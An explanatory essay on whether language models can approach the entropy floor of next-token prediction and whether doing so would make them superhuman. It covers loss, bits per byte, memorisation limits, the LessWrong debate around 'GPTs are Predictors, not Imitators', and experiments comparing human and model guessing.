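# Can large language models come close to perfect prediction of text, and would that make them superhuman?

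## What language models predict and how the prediction is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words, mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the pieces that did come next. The models behind chat assistants and coding tools are first trained this way, and most of them use a kind of neural network called a transformer.

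The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, argues that a good enough predictor of human writing would have to be far more capable than any human. Sceptics doubt that language models will ever predict that well, or that predicting well would make them that capable. To judge between these views, we need to know what the models predict and what a good score would be.

### Tokens and the forward pass

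Before a model processes text, a separate program, the tokenizer, splits it into units called tokens. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, illustrate the options with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, a long sequence for a short sentence. Splitting it into words gives only seven, but the vocabulary then has to hold every English word and still lacks newly coined ones. Developers have settled on a compromise in which common words get their own tokens, rarer words are split into fragments such as "pre" or "ing", and single characters stay in the vocabulary so that it can express any string.

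A token of this kind usually covers about four bytes, according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented letter takes one. The ordinary model in that paper has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, while the current family of transformers described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 262,000.

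The model can use only a limited stretch of preceding text, called the context window, and anything further back has no effect on the prediction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a family of models whose data and training code are all public. These models had a window of 8,192 tokens for most of their training, which was then extended to 65,536.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. It starts with a lookup that turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. In the first, called attention, the layer computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for each token. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, averages their values, giving more weight to those with better-matching keys, and adds the result to the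 token's vector. Information therefore moves between positions only from earlier to later ones. In the second step, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final calculation converts each vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

One pass produces a probability distribution at each position, so a training document of 8,192 tokens supplies thousands of predictions at once. To generate text, the program picks a token from the last distribution, appends it to the input and runs another pass.

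Developers fix the number of layers before training begins. The Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, and the one with 32 billion has 64. In a single pass, the model uses the same number of layers to predict the next token, whether that token completes a common phrase or is part of the product of two ten-digit numbers.

### Loss, and why tokens are a poor unit for it

The loss for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 70%, the loss is −ln 0.7, which is about 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or 0.51 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). At 1%, it is about 4.6 nats. At 100% it is zero, and at 0% it is infinite, so a model risks an infinite loss if it gives any token zero probability. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its tokens, and lower is better.

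The score uses logarithms because they turn the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, into a sum. Measured in bits, this sum is very nearly the size to which a compression program could shrink the text using the model's probabilities, so prediction and compression are in this sense the same task.

Training lowers the loss but doesn't specify how the layers compute their probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. The essay cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities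 by rotating such curves. The phrase "just a next-token predictor" therefore describes what a model is trained to do but explains little about how the model does it.

Loss per token is a bad way to compare models whose tokenizers differ. Take a text of 1,000 bytes. Model A cuts it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 2.4 nats per token; model B cuts it into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 2.8. A looks better. But A's total is 600 nats and B's is 560, so B gave the same text a higher probability. The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer:

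bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

Taking ln 2 ≈ 0.693, we get 0.87 bits per byte for A and 0.81 for B. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so either model could be used to compress this text to roughly a tenth of its size.

In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though researchers often describe it as independent. They scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary and would all tie if the measure were independent of the tokenizer. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and the gap for two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 was 0.88 bits per byte. They also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true probabilities score best, identical predictions get identical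 scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte has only the first two.

That seems the right property to give up when asking how close a model comes to perfect prediction, since the question is about its distance from the true probabilities, not where it started. Using the same number to measure a model's ability is riskier. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and programming, using 85 versions of one network that had different tokenizers but were trained on the same documents. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to +0.02, whereas they would be strongly negative if lower loss went with higher scores.

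Average loss also doesn't show where the loss is concentrated. In models that predict single bytes, Wang and colleagues found that many bytes have almost no loss, while high losses cluster near the boundaries of word-like chunks. Once a word has begun, its remaining letters are easy to predict. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit text from many sources, notes that frequent strings can dominate bits per byte and obscure subtler differences elsewhere. A small drop in average loss may therefore reflect a large improvement on a few difficult tokens.

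### The floor and the excess

Any predictor would have some loss, because writers could have continued in more than one way. Suppose that after the words "She asked for a cup of", and everything before them, the next word is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A predictor that assigns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.36 nats when "tea" comes and 1.20 when "coffee" comes. Its average loss is 0.61, the lowest that any choice of probabilities can achieve. A predictor that assigns 50% to each word averages 0.69, and one that assigns 90% to "tea" and 10% to "coffee" averages 0.76, which is worse than the even split.

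The general statement takes one line of algebra. Write p(y) for the true probability of token y in a given context and q(y) for the model's. The expected cost is −Σ p(y) ln q(y). Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) gives

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which measures how uncertain the token is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities to the true ones. It is never negative, which follows from substituting q(y) ÷ p(y) for z in the inequality ln z ≤ z − 1, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Averaged over contexts, the loss equals the entropy of the next token given the context plus the average divergence, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) sets out.

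The entropy term, also called the irreducible loss, is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on new text with the same context. A model's excess loss is how far its average loss is above this minimum. A near-perfect predictor has an excess loss close to zero, but it can still be very uncertain about what comes next, as in the earlier example, where it would put only 70% on "tea".

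The floor differs between kinds of writing, such as legal boilerplate and poetry. On average, a longer context can lower it but not raise it. The choice of tokenizer doesn't change the floor for a whole text, because reversible tokenization preserves the text's total entropy, as Wang and colleagues point out. This is another reason to measure in bits per byte.

A context several thousand tokens long has typically been written only once, so nobody can count what usually follows it, and the "true" distribution is an idealisation. Researchers can measure a model's loss directly, but they have to estimate the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), with a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

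A model can be well calibrated and still have a large excess loss. A model is calibrated if, for example, the tokens to which it gives a 70% probability come next in 70% of cases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token. It is perfectly calibrated but predicts very badly, because it doesn't use the information in the context. Real models seem to have a much milder form of the same problem. When the same researchers corrected the calibration of 45 trained models, the loss fell by less than 0.34%. Most of the excess therefore appears to come from information that the models fail to extract, rather than from misjudged confidence.

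### Seen text, new text and further training

The floor applies only to new text. A model that has memorised a document can give each successive token a probability near 100%, so its loss on that document drops below the floor, towards zero. Its predictions on text it has not seen do not improve by a matching amount.

Keeping test text separate from training text is hard because text on the web is often duplicated. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared the web pages for Olmo 3, 38.7 billion documents remained after the first filters, and about two thirds of those were exact copies of others. If a tester holds back a page, the training set may well contain a copy of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on web pages collected in August 2026, though new pages can still contain quotes from old ones.

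The version of the model being tested also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Olmo 3's base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion selected for mathematics, code and similar skills, then another 50 to 100 billion that included long documents. The second stage deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, some of it machine-written, so even a base model is no longer trained only to predict human prose.

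The developers made several other models from the base model. They first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the text used in these later stages at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under 1% of the amount used in the first stage. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities are no longer meant to match what a human writer would put next, so a poor loss on ordinary text need not mean that the model has become less able. Claims about the limits of prediction apply most clearly to base models, but most of the impressive results come from models with further training.

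Many of those results also rely on chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Each token of this text takes another forward pass, which uses the earlier tokens as input, so the model can carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8, while the later Olmo 3.1 Think model, which is the same size and uses chain of thought, scores 96.2. The two models also differ in training and test set-up, so the whole gap can't be attributed to chain of thought. Ordinary loss measurements don't involve chain of thought, because they score the probabilities that a single pass produces for the next token of text the model didn't write.

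"Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at a stated task. Whether language models can come close to perfect prediction, and whether that would make them superhuman, depends on the answers to several questions. The first is whether predicting human text requires more than human ability at all. The next are how low the loss can go, on text already seen and on new text, and how quickly adding parameters and data brings a model closer to that floor. Others concern the architecture: what a fixed number of layers can compute, what training can get them to learn, how much text can be predicted well only with long computation, and whether another design predicts better in a fair comparison. The last are how much ability a given drop in loss brings, and whether very large gains would require a new architecture.

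## Whether predicting text demands more than human ability

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post about OpenAI's GPT language models, uses many examples to argue that predicting what a particular person will write can be harder than being that person and writing it. He therefore thinks it misunderstands the task to object, as many do, that a model that learns only from human writing can become at most as able as the people who wrote it.

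### What the writer knew and the predictor has to work out

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose the list's writer multiplied 89 by 97 to get 8,633, which takes a minute on paper. The product comes first in the text, so a predictor has to work out the factors from it. If it can't, and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is 4.4 bits. The lowest possible loss is zero, provided the list always puts the smaller factor first, because the product then determines which factor comes next. Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't manage this for large primes.

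Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the string takes an instant, but for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Someone who publishes a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, only had to compute each hash from the text.

Ordinary documents raise the same difficulty. Scientists run an experiment before they write the results section, but a model predicting that section has only the earlier sections to go on. A news story reports events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. An essayist may revise a paragraph for days, but the model has one forward pass for each token, which Yudkowsky guessed might mean 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a physics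 professor who pauses to think before answering a student, in a transcript that includes the answer but leaves out the thinking.

People also make mistakes, and a predictor does better if it knows which ones. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play someone she knows well, including his mistakes, without being as error-prone as he is. In his most extreme example, a person asked for random words can say anything, but the predictor has to work out what he will say. The person says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and an imagined mind that has read his whole social-media history gives "mongo" a probability of 20%.

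Yudkowsky generalizes from such cases that predicting a particular text takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, arguing that continuing a given text in a way that looks human is even harder than predicting it. The list of hashes suggests he is right. A system that is given a hash and must write a convincing next entry, for a judge who can check hashes, faces the same difficulty as the predictor. The list's author avoided that difficulty only because he chose the text first. Prediction is hard because writers choose, look up or work out things before they write, and the predictor has only what they wrote.

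### The world shaped the text too

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. "GPT-N" stands for some future model in the GPT series. The post begins with the assumption behind the objection, that predicting human text only requires modeling humans. On this view, humans don't know the genome of the next pandemic virus and can't prove the hardest theorems, so a model of them wouldn't need to do either.

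This picture overlooks that people write about things other than people. The internet may contain many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Stockfish chose the moves, even though a person typed or uploaded them, so a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict them better than one that could not. The author says a model has learned chess if it can be used as a good chess engine, by giving it some opening moves labelled as a game between two Stockfish engines and playing whatever move it predicts next. A commenter added the example of stock prices, which in principle nobody could predict perfectly without extraordinary ability.

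The author claims only that human authorship of the internet doesn't rule out a language model learning superhuman chess, not that one will learn it, since the architecture may not be capable of it. This argument is more modest than the one from made-up words and easier to defend, because it doesn't require imagining a mind that reads other minds from their posts. Stockfish already beats every human at chess, and its moves are available to learn from.

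### What the loss rewards and what training delivers

The examples so far support the claim that better prediction still lowers the loss once a model has reached human level, which even Yudkowsky's critics accept. They don't support two other claims that are easily confused with it: that training will carry a model past human level, and that such a model will think unlike a human.

The sharpest of those critics was the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. In a comment on the post, Kulveit replied that this is simply wrong, because part of what a human brain does is predict what its senses will register next, and without limits on resources that task is about as general and as hard as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who helped analyse the data that led to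 the detection of the Higgs boson. That work required a human brain to have a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions, as recorded by a complicated set of detectors and computers.

On Kulveit's account, people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, how they are built and the limits on their resources, not in the difficulty of their task. A predictor with limited resources has to allocate its computation, and any used on "mongo" would be wasted. Someone's systematic errors may be worth predicting, and copying the process that produces them may take the least computation. Random errors are like lottery numbers. Kulveit notes that some people try to predict lottery numbers too, which is very little evidence of what people can do.

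Defenders replied that he had misread the post. One LessWrong reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that it is about the direction in which training pushes a model that is already about as able as a human. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss, and on many kinds of text those changes would still improve the model's inference. Another commenter read "harder than being an actual human" as "harder than doing the task as well as a human does it". On that reading, almost every task is harder than being human, including chess and computing digits of pi, and an AI trained on any of them won't necessarily stop at human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

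A different reviewer thought this was a retreat. The reviewer agreed that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task, but rejected the post's further claim that the task is harder than being human, because more intelligent people do better at the human task as well. This criticism of the wording seems fair, but the answer to the original objection still holds, since it depends only on the weaker claim that being human is not enough.

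Training may not produce the ability that perfect prediction requires. Christiano illustrated this with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if you train a system on this game and it wins 33% of the time, you can't infer anything interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. The example also shows a weakness in the argument about the direction of training. A predictor that can't decrypt the move gives each option a probability of one third and has a loss of 1.58 bits. Breaking the encryption would reduce the loss to zero, but a partial decryption method may not reduce it at all, so there may be no series of small improvements for training to follow.

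A commenter called titotal asked how well a model would play chess if its training data contained every human game but no computer games. titotal argued that it would learn to predict the moves of a champion such as Magnus Carlsen, which requires a brilliant understanding of chess, but that the chess engine Stockfish would still easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner first, one can tell a good enough predictor that White wins and ask for White's moves. titotal conceded that this might beat the best human, but said the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

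A model trained on human games can also play better than the people who played them, because individual errors cancel out. If ten players each blunder on a tenth of their moves, but in different positions, the move most of them would make is nearly always sound. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* believed this had happened with the Maia chess programs, each trained on human games at one skill level. To the commenter's knowledge, at least the weaker ones play much better than the people they learned from. Cancelling out errors makes a model better than the average contributor, but it's less clear that it would make the model better than the best contributor.

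### Whether a good predictor would think like a person

Yudkowsky added that because GPTs' task is harder than being human and so different from it, it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do. This doesn't follow from the task alone. Kulveit pointed out that limited resources could push a predictor towards thinking as the human would or towards producing the same output by very inhuman means. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. If the theory is right, prediction has already produced human thought.

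People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times give a rough measure of what they predict. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but in studies from about 2022 onwards, which used more powerful models with far more training data, better predictors have matched them worse. Readers often struggle badly with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, while the models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty. Older models didn't match people closely either. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-2 and two other models gave next words much lower probabilities than people's own guesses implied. These studies compare outputs, so they can't settle how the models work inside, but they give some support to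 Yudkowsky's expectation.

Christiano agreed that GPTs would think in ways very unlike humans, but he also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. Measuring the loss can't settle this. He suggested testing it by having the model predict the outcome of a news story, then having it predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about that outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that humans use, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

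He thought each method was better in some ways. The model has picked up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he thought having it imitate human reasoning was the most useful approach for most economically valuable work. He expected that a model close to perfect prediction would not need the human steps, except as a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models came near that limit, and until then only experiments can show which kind of thinking contributes more.

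### People against models at guessing the next token

The most direct way to measure how well humans predict text is to have them do it. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two such experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of English web text, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. At the time, a commonly cited presentation put human perplexity at about 12 and that of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 20.5. Perplexity is two to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 12 equally likely words. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The figure came from extending a fitted curve far beyond the study's data.

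In the first experiment, 60 people went through random passages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses in all. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. They were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

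Guessing one token isn't quite what models are trained to do, so the second experiment estimated the human loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can say how much likelier one token is than another. Write h(x) for the probability that a person gives to token x. Since all the probabilities add up to one, the probability of the true token y is

h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ [h(x) ÷ h(y)]

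where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the only options were "tea", "coffee" and "water", and someone thought coffee half as likely as tea and water a tenth as likely, the sum for "tea" would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 and its probability 62.5%. To avoid asking about every token, the researchers drew about ten alternatives for each passage from a small model, GPT-2 small, and weighted the answers to allow for the rest. Of the 54 people who took part, 19 completed a set of 40 comparisons and 11 completed a set of 80, which gave 1,640 in all. The human perplexity came out higher than that of the language models scored in the same way.

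The second result is the weaker of the two. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and participants could choose only among 11 levels between 1% and 99%. Some found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs would score badly even if they had a good sense of what comes next. The sampling also makes the estimated loss too low, but that can't explain why people did worse.

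Part of the gap in the first experiment may exist because the participants hadn't studied how the tokenizer splits text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. That filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so the reason the gap shrank is uncertain. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the GPT-Neo models were about equally accurate on passages they had and hadn't trained on. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that with enough practice some people might beat models with up to about a billion parameters, but that even the best people would very probably lose to much larger ones.

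All of those models are now several generations old. The closest comparable study since then, *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), uses another language and single characters instead of tokens. In it, 184 volunteers guessed the next letter in sentences from news articles, using a method that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised in 1951. The number of guesses they needed gives only a range for their score, 0.60 to 1.20 bits per character. On the same articles, which appeared after its training ended, the best version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.717 and the smallest scored 0.980.

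The models easily beat the upper human figure, but that figure depends heavily on which volunteers are included. Lavreniuk and colleagues dropped the worst 65% of sessions because they judged that many volunteers weren't trying hard. The figure would have been 1.83 with no sessions dropped and 0.90 with 80% dropped. Some participants reported that they could look the sentences up online. The models also saw capitals and punctuation, which the volunteers did not. The study fits the earlier finding that models are ahead, but it can't prove that finding because the best score still falls inside the human range.

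*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) reports a smaller comparison, in which 13 people tried to predict the next clause of a story. With one attempt at each, ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who tried them could, though it may have memorised the story.

None of these studies tested people who had trained for years, as chess masters do, because no such experts exist for this game. The studies support only the claim that models predict text better than ordinary people with a few hours' practice.

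### Why the win stayed narrow

GPT-2 wrote far less coherently than a person, yet small models of its kind could beat people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them. A predictor also gains from learning details that no reader would notice, such as how often a particular kind of website uses a particular phrase.

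The loss also counts every token equally. Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model would check whether it predicts "Kenya" next, but in training, predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires real reasoning. A model that does one bit better than a person on each of the other 99, and five bits worse on that one, is still ahead by an average of 0.94 bits per token. It would be better than a person at predicting text overall but worse at the reasoning people want an able machine to do.

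Much of the models' lead seems to come from memory. Oh and Linzen attribute it to how much text the models are trained on, how much of it they retain, and their near-perfect recall of the passage they are reading. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" when many readers can't, and it can repeat a passage from many pages earlier almost word for word. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise warns that stored general knowledge may confound the comparison with humans, and that a model that outperforms them may still be poor at planning.

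An exchange between LessWrong users dxu and habryka in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* suggests that we should expect lopsided abilities. dxu asked whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output began to match human output. habryka predicted that it would develop many vastly superhuman capabilities by then, such as knowing more facts than any human alive, predicting text better and writing code faster.

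When Shlegeris and colleagues wrote their paper, some people still outperformed language models on the MATH competition problems. Olmo 3.1 Think now gets nearly all of those problems right. Reinforcement learning and a chain of thought helped it do so, whereas GPT-3 had beaten people at guessing the next token without either.

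## How low the loss can go on text already seen and on new text

A model that beats people at guessing the next token may still be far from the limit, since people may be far from it too. The limit on training text depends on how much the model can store, while the limit on new text depends on how unpredictable the text itself is, which nobody knows exactly.

### Storing the training text

Predicting the training data perfectly only requires enough storage. *Next-token Prediction Capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that even a single-layer transformer can do it, given enough parameters. In the proof, the attention step turns each distinct context (the run of preceding tokens) into a different number. The weights that produce these numbers can be random, because it doesn't matter which number each context gets. A hidden layer with as many units as there are distinct contexts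 then expands each number into a vector, so that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Solving a system of linear equations then gives output weights that assign any desired probabilities to the token after each context.

The probabilities of V possible tokens add up to one, so V − 1 numbers specify them. Storing them separately for n contexts therefore takes about n × V parameters. Madden and colleagues also prove that if the probabilities can take any values, a model whose output varies smoothly with its parameters needs at least that many, up to a constant factor.

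In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, nearly every token has a unique context, because long passages rarely recur except on copied pages. The formula multiplies the number of contexts by the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 1.5 quintillion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a large model with public weights, has 671 billion parameters, about two million times fewer.

Real text takes far fewer bits to store than this formula suggests, because the formula covers the worst case, in which every context has its own arbitrary set of probabilities. Most contexts in a real corpus occur only once. For each of those, the model only has to store which token came next, which takes at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

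Madden and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on up to 1,000 stories from TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, cutting each story to its first ten tokens. For the largest sample, which had 2,637 distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 690, the formula gives 1.8 million parameters, but fewer than 40,000 were enough to bring the training loss to within 1% of its minimum. That minimum was above zero because many of the stories begin with the same words and then diverge, so no model can be certain of the next token at those points.

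Counting bits gives a better estimate for the larger corpus. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens make 60 trillion bytes. Suppose the floor for this text is 0.46 bits per byte, the estimate by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues given earlier. Then even a perfect predictor of this kind of text would have to store a further 28 trillion bits to reproduce the corpus. Parameters are commonly stored at 16-bit precision, so each can hold at most 16 bits, and the model would need at least 1.7 trillion parameters or so. Training is unlikely to use them that efficiently. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would need about 7 trillion. Duplicated pages would reduce both figures, since a model only has to store a page once.

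By this estimate, DeepSeek-V3 could store less than two fifths of such a corpus even if it used all its parameters for storage. A model of that size is therefore too small to memorise the whole corpus, but only by a factor of three to ten, not two million.

A model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training text need not be able to do anything else. In the one-layer construction, attention only gives each context a different label, and Madden and colleagues show that a weighted average of the token vectors would work just as well. Such a model would reproduce every list of factors and every chess game in its corpus without being able to factor a number or choose a move.

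### Telling memory from prediction

A model that has memorised text has a lower loss on its training text than on comparable new text. The number of bits in the model's parameters limits how wide this gap can be on average. The whole corpus could be transmitted by sending the parameters, followed by the text compressed with the model's probabilities. On average, the total message can't be shorter than the entropy of the corpus. The training loss therefore can't be below the floor by more than the number of bits in the parameters divided by the number of bytes in the corpus. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.18 bits per byte. With a floor of 0.46, the average loss on the training text would be at least 0.28.

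This limit applies to the average loss, and the loss on individual pages can be much lower. Storing a page that appears a hundred times in the corpus takes no more room than storing one that appears once, but it reduces the training loss a hundred times as much. We should therefore expect a model to memorise frequently repeated text first, and to predict a page that appeared once about as well as a new one.

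The gap measures memory only if the two sets of text differ solely in whether the model trained on them. Otherwise, the loss can even be lower on the new text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues scored several models on 96 passages from C4, a collection of web pages gathered in 2019, and on 96 passages from pages collected in August 2026. The models are more likely to have seen the older pages, yet DeepSeek-V3's loss was 0.43 nats per byte on those and 0.37 on the recent ones. The other four models tested on both also did better on the recent pages. The recent passages were presumably easier to predict. The researchers warn that differences between the two collections make it impossible to isolate memorisation this way.

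To find text that the models hadn't seen, they kept only long passages of English prose that mentioned a date between June and August, and took no more than one page from each group of related websites. Even so, a page that mentions a recent date may be older than the date suggests.

Near-perfect prediction is a sensible target only on new text. A model could reach a loss close to zero on its training text just by memorizing it, but it can reduce its loss on new text only by using regularities that carry over from what it has read. Any claim that prediction requires ability has to be about loss on new text, so we need to know how low that loss can go.

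### Asking people to guess and to bet

The oldest way to estimate the floor is Shannon's guessing game of 1951, which the Ukrainian study described earlier also used. The player guesses each letter until they get it right. Shannon realised that the numbers of guesses contain the same information as the text, because an exact copy of the player, given only the numbers, could recover the text by making the same guesses and stopping each time at the stated number. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers, which Shannon used as the upper end of his range. For example, if someone needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for the remaining 10%, the entropy of those numbers is 0.92 bits per letter.

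The same percentages could come from a guesser who was equally unsure about every letter, or from one who was sure of most letters and unsure of the rest. The lower end of the range comes from the most predictable case, in which 70% of the letters are certain and each of the other 30% has three equally likely options. The first guess is still right 80% of the time, because it also succeeds on a third of the uncertain letters, but the entropy is only 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits per letter. Since both cases produce the same guess counts, the game gives a range for the entropy rather than a single figure.

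The upper end of the range holds however badly the person guesses, but the lower end holds only if they always try letters in order of their true probability. Nobody does this perfectly, so the true floor could lie below the whole range obtained from human players.

Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with betting in 1978. Before each letter appears, the player divides their money among the 27 possible symbols (26 letters and a space), and the stake on the right symbol pays out 27-fold. A player who put 80% on the right letter now has 21.6 times as much money, while one who spreads the money evenly always breaks even. If the money grows by a factor W over n letters, then

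average loss = log₂ 27 − (log₂ W) ÷ n bits per letter

because each letter multiplies the money by 27 times the fraction staked on it. In the long run, money grows fastest for a player who stakes in proportion to the true probabilities. A good player's bets therefore reveal how sure they are, which a sequence of guesses doesn't. Betting gives a tighter bound than guessing, but the result is still the loss of a human predictor. It is too high by whatever the player failed to notice, and also by any misjudgement about how much to stake.

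*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shannon's game gave an estimate of about 1 bit per character for English, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols were equally likely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives about 1.3 bits per character for contexts of roughly 100 characters. Neither figure is directly comparable with a modern model's bits per byte, because the model also has to predict capitals, punctuation and digits but can use much more context.

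### Using a model's loss as an upper bound

Unlike a person, a model can predict text without tiring, and it outputs its probabilities directly. Since excess loss is never negative, any model's loss on new text is an upper bound on the floor, but we don't know how far above the floor it is.

Zhong and colleagues applied this to 925 human-written stories from Reddit. They fitted a line to the total loss of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on each story against the story's length, and the slope was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. They consider this consistent with Shannon's 1 bit per character, assuming three to four characters per token. The agreement is loose, because five characters per token is also within the usual range for English, and the loss per character falls from 1.23 bits with three characters per token to 0.74 with five.

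The same paper also estimates the entropy without predicting tokens. Zhong and colleagues had a language model divide each story into at most four coherent parts, then divide each part again, and so on down to single tokens, which turned the story into a tree. They compared these trees with ones built by placing the divisions at random. The random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 from the model's loss.

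The researchers matched the stories' real trees to the random ones only in how large their parts are. Real divisions follow clauses and scenes, which makes them less varied than random ones, so the entropy of the real trees could be much lower than the random trees' 2.5 nats. If the real trees were as varied as the random ones, 2.5 nats would be a lower bound on the stories' entropy, close to the upper bound, because a fixed procedure for dividing a text can't produce more entropy than the text contains. Zhong and colleagues claim only that tree structure accounts for a large part of the uncertainty, since their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world.

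### How the loss falls with context

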